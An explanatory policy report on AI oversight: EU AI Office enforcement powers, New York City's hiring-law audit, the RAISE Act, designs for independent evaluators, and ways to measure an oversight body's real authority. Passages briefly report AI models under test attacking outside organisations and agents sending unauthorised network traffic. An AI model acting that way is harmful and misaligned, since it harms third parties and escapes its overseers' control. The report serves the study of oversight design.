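The White House accord leaves companies to hire their own auditors and sets no penalty if they ignore what the auditors find. Public authorities with statutory powers can, at least in law, demand information and punish a company that withholds it. The European Commission has had such powers over developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Since July 2023, New York City has had them over employers that use hiring algorithms, and state auditors have examined how well the city used its powers.

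### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, responsible for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, every developer of such a model must document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of its training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

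The table lists the Commission's powers in order of severity. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first two, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German news item, describes the next two. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the limits on fines.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
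|---|---|---|
| Request information | Ask for documents and anything else needed to show that a developer meets its duties | Yes, since late August |
| Evaluate a model | Examine the model itself if the information is insufficient | None |
| Order measures | Require the developer to reduce a risk | None |
| Restrict the market | Limit a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled | None |
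| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so by default the model stays on the market until officials act. How soon they can act depends on what they know. METR had to negotiate with OpenAI for transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the AI Office can threaten to fine a developer for giving a false answer.

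Some information requests from the AI Office carry a weaker threat of fines than others. According to Mondaq, when the office asks about certain AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request but risks a fine if it sends a misleading reply. If the office makes the request by formal decision, an incomplete reply can also lead to a fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first requests to model developers were titled "Simple request for information". But the AI Act separately allows the Commission to fine model developers for failing to comply with a request, so ignoring even a simple one would be risky.

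The maximum fine, 3% of a year's turnover, is about eleven days' revenue. A developer that takes in €10 billion a year could be fined up to €300 million. If it sees a one in ten chance of paying the full amount, the expected cost is €30 million, roughly a day's revenue. Skipping a few weeks of tests to beat a competitor could easily be worth more. The Commission's strongest sanction, taking the model off the European market, would cost the developer far more than a fine, but the Commission may hesitate to use it because it would also hurt European companies that rely on the model.

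### What the AI Office has done

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. He says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, while Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mondaq may be giving the date of the announcement, because Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the office's aims that weekend.

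Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. A company could apparently avoid the second kind by joining the talks. That is a sensible use of limited staff if the talks produce the missing summaries, but it also lets companies delay publishing them.

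In October, Virkkunen said the EU AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests for information about their models' attacks on outside organisations. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, so it used its legal right to request information. The public doesn't know whether the replies were any better. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies and that the requests didn't mean anyone had broken the law.

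Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the models were being tested, while many of the Act's duties concern models already on the European market. The release date also matters, because developers have extra time to make models released before August 2025 comply. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. If she is wrong, the office has strong powers over a finished product but much weaker ones over the internal tests in which the incidents happened.

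The office also needs people who can judge what developers send. The Commission can use recommendations from a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler, and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. It is also building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely only on developers' accounts. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. The number who can test an advanced model matters more, and it must be a good deal smaller.

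### National authorities

The AI Office enforces only part of the Act. According to Mondaq, its role includes supervising AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other systems. For example, if a bank buys a tool for screening loan applicants from a specialist company, a national authority will normally be responsible for it.

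EU member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk uses, including human review, which gives the late countries more time. But a government can name an authority without giving it a budget or anyone who understands the systems, so the number of countries that have named one is a poor measure of readiness. The authorities' technical staff numbers and inspection budgets would be better measures.

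### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer's main duties are to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

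The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. But if an employer sees only a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost is about $5,500, which may be less than the price of a proper bias audit.

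In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls and rechecked its work.

The department looked at 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results.

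The 17 are potential violations, and a full investigation might rule some out. But even if only half are real, the department missed most of them. The department had the legal power to act, but DLA Piper reports that it hadn't used its own formal workbook for such reviews or drawn on the expertise of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The sample also left out the companies most likely to be breaking the law, because every company in it had published something. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found bias audits from only 18. That doesn't prove the other 373 broke the law, since some may not use tools that require an audit.

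Others may have decided for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore argue that a recruiter makes the final choice and treats the score as one factor among many. If the recruiter in fact approves nearly everyone the tool ranks highly, a review that is only a formality has kept the tool outside the law. An outsider can't tell from the company's website whether this is happening.

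### Why complaints missed the violations

The department mostly waited for complaints, the "fire alarm" method. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company, reports two complaints in two years.

Part of the explanation is that the city's system for receiving complaints didn't work. When auditors called the city's general hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The auditors made only 12 calls, according to the same blog post, so the true failure rate is uncertain, but it was clearly high. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer the complaint was about. Timko and Schmidt add that the city didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

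A working hotline would still have missed many violations. When an employer breaks the law by not telling candidates about its tool, they don't know they have a reason to complain. Even candidates who know about the tool see only their own result, like the women whom Amazon's system marked down.

Suppose a tool unfairly rejects 1,000 people. If 10% of them learn that an algorithm was involved, 5% of those complain, and a quarter of the complaints reach the right office, the department will hear from about one person. If the hotline sent every complaint to the right office, the department would hear from five. An inspector who asked the employer for all 1,000 records wouldn't need anyone to complain.

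The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Relying on complaints for that reason is reasonable for a city agency with many laws to enforce, but the department's claim about violations is weak because it had barely looked for them. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better tracking of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had found.

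The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450 and to create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy is to enforce existing laws and strengthen the city's ability to challenge technology companies.

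In September 2026, the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over its treatment of workers. DoorDash must also set up a system that lets workers send details of their trips directly to the department. So the department, which found one violation of the hiring law, Local Law 144, can impose large sanctions under another law. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but mentions no penalty under it. One likely reason for the difference is that delivery workers can see when their pay is late or too low. The settlement also came under new leadership, though, so this may not be the whole explanation.

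### New York State's RAISE Act

New York State will gain powers over AI developers when its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers of advanced models will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and publish how they manage severe risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

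A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The penalties alone are unlikely to deter the largest companies, though the bad publicity might. Nobody has used these powers yet, so they are evidence only of what the state is allowed to do. An early test will come when a victim or a journalist reveals an incident, because the office can then check whether the developer had already reported it.

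### How to read a low number of sanctions

An authority that punishes almost no one, like a committee that never halts a release, may be weak, or it may be so effective that companies obey. The number of sanctions isn't enough to tell which, because it depends on how many companies break the rules, how often the authority notices and how often it then acts. The invented example below shows two authorities with the same record.

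| | Effective authority | Weak authority |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 100 | 100 |
| Share that break the rules | 2% | 60% |
| Chance that the authority detects a violation | 80% | 3% |
| Chance that it punishes a detected violation | 90% | 80% |
| Expected number of sanctions | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Expected violations among 25 companies chosen at random | 0.5 | 15 |

The last row shows the most useful extra information. Independent inspectors can estimate how many companies break the rules by examining a random sample, whether or not anyone has complained. Rechecking cases the authority has closed shows how much it misses, as the Comptroller's review did in New York. Test complaints show whether real ones would reach the authority.

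By these standards, New York City's few sanctions under the hiring law seem to reflect weak enforcement during the period the Comptroller examined. The department missed most of the likely violations at companies it had reviewed, and most test complaints were misdirected. The review doesn't show how common violations were across the city, because the 32 companies weren't chosen at random. National Law Review warns employers not to assume that limited enforcement means low risk, since a structured review can find violations that complaints don't reveal. For the same reason, the public can't take a lack of fines as a sign of compliance.

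An authority can also get results without punishing anyone. For example, a request for information may lead a developer to improve its security, which a count of fines would not show. To count such cases, outsiders would need to know what each company did before the request, what it changed afterwards and when. The Commission could publish totals without naming companies, but these might include developers that would have made the changes anyway, particularly after an incident that also worried their customers and investors.

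The Commission has good reasons for not yet having fined any model developer. Its powers are only four months old, the duties are being phased in, and the Act lets officials hold a structured dialogue with a developer before they order a measure. The Commission has been willing to fine technology companies under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. That law began to bind the platforms in March 2024, and the first fines followed 13 months later. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the same law, etailment reports.

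Critics can reply that developers release new models every few months, so a 13-month process may end after the model is obsolete. They can also point to the dispute over whether the Act covers internal tests, which more time alone won't settle. New York City's department had two years, so the newness of its powers doesn't explain its problem. By August 2027, the AI Office will have had its powers for a year, and the extra time for older models will have run out. If the office still hasn't evaluated a model by then, the newness of its powers will be a much weaker excuse.

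## Designing an oversight body and measuring its real authority

New York City's consumer department could fine employers under the hiring law but found almost no violations. The village committees of Uttar Pradesh could drop a teacher they had hired, but hardly anyone knew the committees existed. Designers of AI oversight bodies can learn from such failures. However, most experiments on oversight bodies took place in schools, clinics, factories and village projects, so designers first have to decide how much of that evidence applies to AI oversight.

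### What carries over from schools to AI

School committees and AI evaluators both depend on the people they oversee. In Niger, committees in one-teacher schools spent grant money on the teacher whose attendance they were supposed to monitor, and METR needs developers to keep inviting it. Both kinds of oversight can also lack sanctions. The White House accord attaches no penalty to a bad audit, and the school ratings in Madhya Pradesh had no consequences. Overload is better documented outside the school trials, as with the code reviewers whose workload doubled, but it may also help explain why officials in Madhya Pradesh didn't visit schools more often after the assessments.

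Acting too late can do much more harm in AI than in a school, where children may lose a year of lessons. A model that can attack other companies' systems may do serious harm before anyone reacts. Trials in which later checks worked well, such as the road audits in Indonesia, are therefore weak evidence about irreversible decisions. AI also changes faster than a school, where a committee can watch the same teacher for years. A developer may replace a model within months, so a careful review can be out of date by the time it appears.

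Few people can judge a model's test results, but an AI oversight body, unlike a village, can hire specialists. The finding that committees do worse where few adults can read may therefore not apply. A more likely problem is that the specialists resemble the people they check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. It cites research that found close social ties between the two groups and similar views of AI risk.

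Developers are also much richer than teachers. A teacher can do a committee member a favour, but a developer can offer contracts, jobs and computing power, and can afford a long legal dispute. An arrangement that keeps a village monitor honest may therefore fail with an AI evaluator. The pollution auditors in Gujarat are a closer comparison because they were professionals paid by companies.

### Four published proposals

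Nobody has tested these proposals in a trial, but together they cover most of the choices a designer faces. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the options for a board that a company creates to reduce the risks from its own AI. In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos drew on their experience at Meta's Oversight Board to list the minimum features of an oversight body. Kalkar and colleagues describe a system in which licensed evaluators would check AI products against set requirements. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers first publish who can stop a project, and later accept a supervisor with that power.

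| | Schuett and colleagues | Yoshino and Lemos | Kalkar and colleagues | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | A company | A company | Legislators | Developers by contract, later legislators |
| Main power | Anything from advice to binding decisions | Binding decisions on some matters, public replies to advice on others | Findings that a regulator or court can act on | Stopping a short list of actions |
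| Access to information | Several sources, including trusted employees | Not on the list | A written request, with binding arbitration | The same access as an employee |
| Funding | Indirect, for example through a trust | Irrevocable | Compulsory fees in a common fund | A common fund |
| Check on the overseer | Possibly a central board that oversees ethics boards | Published, reasoned decisions | Hidden tests and quality reviews | Publication of its funding, decisions and mistakes |

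It is surprising that Yoshino and Lemos don't list a right to information, because Facebook declined to answer some questions from their own board in the Trump case. The proposals also come from interested parties. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, and *Who Can Say No?* discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. These interests are a reason to compare the proposals with the evidence, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

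### Defaults, information and appointments

The case for blocking projects by default until the body approves them is mostly theoretical, and it applies when an unwanted project would do great harm. The procurement trial in Pakistan is stronger evidence, and it shows the drawbacks of waiting for approval. Together they support requiring prior approval for a few dangerous steps and checking the rest afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three such steps: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

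Voting rules can matter as much as the default. Suppose a ten-member board needs seven votes for any decision and only six members attend. The board can't decide anything, so a release goes ahead unless it needs the board's approval. Schuett and colleagues warn that high voting thresholds can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board can't respond to an emergency if only the company can call a special meeting.

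Approvals also go out of date. Erpenbach recommends that company boards treat major model updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software as events that may reopen an approval. This means more reviews, and someone has to decide what counts as a major update.

The best experimental evidence on information comes from remote Indonesia, where pupils gained most when teachers' pay depended on reliable camera records. The evidence for AI is limited to individual cases. In one, OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, which will send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because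 a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The terms make confidential warnings difficult. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could see OpenAI's internal chat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that no standards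 for these assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitration authority, rather than the company, make the binding decision on what an evaluator can access. Before testing, the evaluator would write down what evidence it needs and why. The company could object and offer a substitute, and the authority would then decide. If important records were still missing, the evaluator could formally report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't get a clean result by withholding them. The main drawback is a greater risk of leaks, which Kalkar and colleagues would limit with security checks on evaluators and controlled environments that restrict copying.

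The evidence on appointments is weaker, consisting of theory about how boards lose their independence and a few cases, such as Google's council. The lottery for auditors in Gujarat adds only a little evidence, because it was one part of a package. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose a board's first members and that the board choose later ones. They think members should be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaching the board's code of conduct, and never for their substantive decisions.

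Yoshino and Lemos also want staggered terms, which slow down any attempt to take over a board. If one of five seats comes up each year, it takes three rounds of appointments to replace a majority, even when the board is incompetent.

### Who pays

The strongest evidence on funding comes from the same Gujarat package, which also paid auditors from a central pool. Kalkar and colleagues add the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

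They propose a compulsory fee that companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator then chooses the evaluator. They would reserve part of the fund for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Such a fund needs a law, and whoever sets the fee gains influence over the evaluators. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes international monitoring, funded mainly by charitable foundations, for signs that people are losing control of AI. But foundations close to governments have interests of their own, and the monitors would have to compete with AI developers' salaries to recruit staff.

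Legislators have so far done less. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to have annual audits from 2028 by outside auditors who are financially independent of them. A California law of September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified evaluators but doesn't require developers to use one.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, states that outside evaluators working with AI developers should accept no payment that depends on their findings. This conflicts with the theory of collusion, which recommends rewarding an overseer for reporting a fault. A compromise is suggested by the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, which rewarded correct readings whether they were good or bad for the factory.

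### Sanctions, overrides and publicity

A sanction has to be strong enough to matter but not so drastic that nobody dares to use it. The best evidence that sanctions matter comes again from remote Indonesia and, less directly, from Gujarat, where honest audits went to a regulator that could close factories. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend escalating from a question to a warning to an order. A warning has little force if nobody expects an order to follow. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which used many of its powers over Credit Suisse but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

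An oversight body usually has weaker sanctions under a contract than under a law. Schuett and colleagues note that if a company ignores a binding decision by its ethics board, the worst legal consequence is liability under the contract, which a rich developer may be willing to accept. Heavier penalties also have a drawback, because the developer then gains more if an overseer stays silent.

A higher authority may also overrule an oversight body, as Rajasthan's health administration did when it excused absent nurses. That evidence was gathered during a randomised trial, while the evidence about AI developers is mostly about documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 developers and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. OpenAI, whose policy lets the board reverse management's decisions, shared the highest score,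 90%. The board's conflict with staff and investors in 2023 suggests that it may be unable to use this right when they oppose it.

As a safeguard, Schuett and colleagues mention letting a company's directors override its ethics board only with an equally large majority. If 80% of the ethics board opposed a release, 80% of the directors would have to vote for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing every override with the name of the person responsible and the reason. Both rules make it harder to correct an overseer who is wrong.

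Publicity takes few resources, but it helps only if some readers can put pressure on the company. Report cards achieved little in the larger Ugandan trial, while METR's right to tell readers what was missing may have helped it get more data from OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full findings to the company and the licensing authority, and publishing a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose naming whoever approved a risky decision but withholding the names of employees who objected, so that junior staff can object safely. Like heavier penalties, publicity has the drawback of making silence more valuable.

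### A staffing example

Even a body with strong powers needs time to use them. In an invented example, an oversight body has 240 staff-days a year and 60 releases to check. A thorough review takes 12 staff-days, so the body can do 20 and give the other 40 releases only a quick look at the paperwork, which takes almost no time. A thorough review catches 60% of serious faults, and a quick one catches 5%.

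If the body chooses the 20 at random, a third of the faults get a thorough review. It catches

1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 5% = 23%

If the company's management upholds 70% of the objections, the body stops 16% of the faults. Now suppose the body first sorts the releases by likely risk, a step known as triage, and that 80% of the faults end up among the 20 it reviews thoroughly. It then catches

80% × 60% + 20% × 5% = 49%

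If its objections are also binding, it stops all of these.

| Share of serious faults stopped | Management upholds 70% of objections | Objections are binding |
|---|---|---|
| 20 releases chosen at random | 16% | 23% |
| 20 releases chosen by triage | 34% | 49% |
| Twice the staff, 40 releases chosen at random | 29% | 42% |

With the same staff, triage and binding objections triple the share of faults that the body stops. Triage alone raises that share more than doubling the staff would. If reviewers spend four of the 12 days in each thorough review chasing records, an information right that ended the delay would let them do 30 such reviews instead of 20.

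Inspectors in Gujarat chose which factories to inspect much better than a lottery did, so good triage seems possible. But developers may learn which features attract a thorough review and make risky releases look routine. If the 20 releases the body reviewed contained only 10% of the faults, it would catch about 10%, less than half as many as with a random choice. Reserving a few of the 20 reviews for randomly chosen releases would help the body notice if this was happening.

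### Counting overruled proposals

An oversight body's charter doesn't show whether the body performs like the 16% or the 49% version in the example. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by using questionnaires, looking at whom the decisions benefit, counting how often superiors overrule proposals, or finding out "who gets courted in the organization". They warn that each method needs more careful attention than they could give it.

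The most obvious way to measure an oversight body's real authority is to count the proposals it overrules. But, as with halts by OpenAI's safety committee, a low count may only mean that people don't submit proposals they expect to be rejected. Suppose a developer plans 60 releases in each of two years, and the oversight body would reject six of them each time. In the first year the developer submits all 60, and the body rejects 10%. By the second year the developer has learned what the body objects to, so it drops five of the six in advance and submits 55, of which the body rejects one, or about 2%. The body prevented six releases in both years, although its rejection rate fell by about four-fifths.

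Dated records of early plans would reveal the five dropped releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. A developer could manipulate that number too, by adding something objectionable to a plan and withdrawing it later. Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask developers to show that someone has used the power to stop a project or tested that power under independent observation, or to admit that neither has happened.

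Questionnaires can reveal problems that don't appear in official records. In Uttar Pradesh, for example, some people listed as committee members said they weren't members. Researchers could similarly ask a developer's engineers who could stop next week's release, then compare their answers with the company's charter.

### Planted faults

Planted faults test whether an oversight body can find problems. A tester hides a known fault in the material that reviewers examine, such as a record in which an agent ignores its instructions, and checks whether they notice it. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, and would mix some into routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests.

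The results are imprecise when there are few tests. If reviewers catch 5 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of their success rate is 25%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 9% to 49%. If the planted faults resemble real ones, the body could be as poor as the one that chose releases at random or about as good as the one with effective triage. If reviewers caught 20 of 80, the interval would narrow to about 16% to 36%, which would rule out the better of the two. But a small body can't handle 80 tests a year without neglecting its real work, so several bodies might have to pool their results.

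A developer that planted the faults itself could choose easy ones, so an independent tester should plant them and must make sure that none reach customers. Even a perfect score shows only that reviewers find the kinds of faults the tester thought of. It doesn't show that anyone acts on what they find, so observers still need to follow what happens to real objections.

### Delays and reprisals

How long an oversight body waits for information it requests shows whether its right to that information works in practice. METR got most of its transcripts only after its second visit to OpenAI. The average wait can mislead because it leaves out requests the developer never grants. If a developer grants eight of ten requests within two days and ignores the other two, the average wait is at most two days, but the two missing records may be the important ones. The share of requests granted within a fixed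 period, 80% in this example, is a better measure, especially with a list of the requests not granted.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose publishing how long it takes to build each new model and how long independent reviewers need for a review whose scope they set in advance. A growing gap between the two would suggest that checks are falling behind, though no particular ratio marks a danger point. They also suggest measuring the delay between seeing a problem and understanding it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

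Another measure is whether, after a decision the company dislikes, members keep their seats and the body keeps its budget and access to information. Most of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman soon left the board. One case proves little about other bodies, and most boards are too small for meaningful statistics. The evidence would be stronger if, across many bodies, members who had opposed management lost their seats much more often than their colleagues did.

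Aghion and Tirole's question about who gets courted is also useful here. If executives lobby a safety committee before a release, they probably believe its decision matters. But lobbying can also be an early sign that the company is trying to win the committee over.

### Delay, false reassurance and capture

A common objection to strong oversight is that it slows down useful work. Suppose thorough reviews in the staffing example also lead the body to object to 10% of sound releases, and six of the 60 releases have a serious fault. With triage and binding objections, the body stops about three faulty releases a year and holds up one or two sound ones. If only one of the 60 is faulty, the body holds up about four sound releases for every faulty one it stops. Those delays may still be worthwhile if the fault could cause a disaster, but not if it would only annoy customers.

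Designers can limit delays by requiring approval only for the most dangerous steps and by setting deadlines for reviews. But a reviewer who runs out of time has to approve or refuse without knowing enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that oversight has fixed costs, which the largest developers can absorb most easily. Shared review services would help smaller developers but wouldn't remove their disadvantage.

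Overseers may become too cautious if people blame them for every accident and never for a needless delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. They would judge a decision by how well the decision-maker used the evidence available at the time. This standard is fairer, but it requires a good record of what the decision-maker knew.

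Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board. A weak oversight body can therefore be worse than none. Suppose a developer's own staff would catch 50% of serious faults without an oversight body, but only 30% with one. If the body stops 16% of the remaining faults, 59% of all faults get through, compared with 50% without the body. If it stops 49% of them, only 36% get through. Since a body may look stronger than it is, there is good reason to measure its performance before others start to rely on it.

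The other main objection is that developers or politicians may capture a powerful body. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing authority recheck a mix of random evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that prompted credible complaints. In the staffing example, repeating two of the 20 thorough reviews would take 24 staff-days, a tenth of the body's budget. But someone could capture the authority too, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that there is "no last checker".

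A developer would find it harder to win over two oversight bodies with different funders and members than one. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would make it easier to notice if one had become too lenient. This protection is weaker if the evaluators all come from the same small professional circle, because they may miss the same problems even if no one has won them over.
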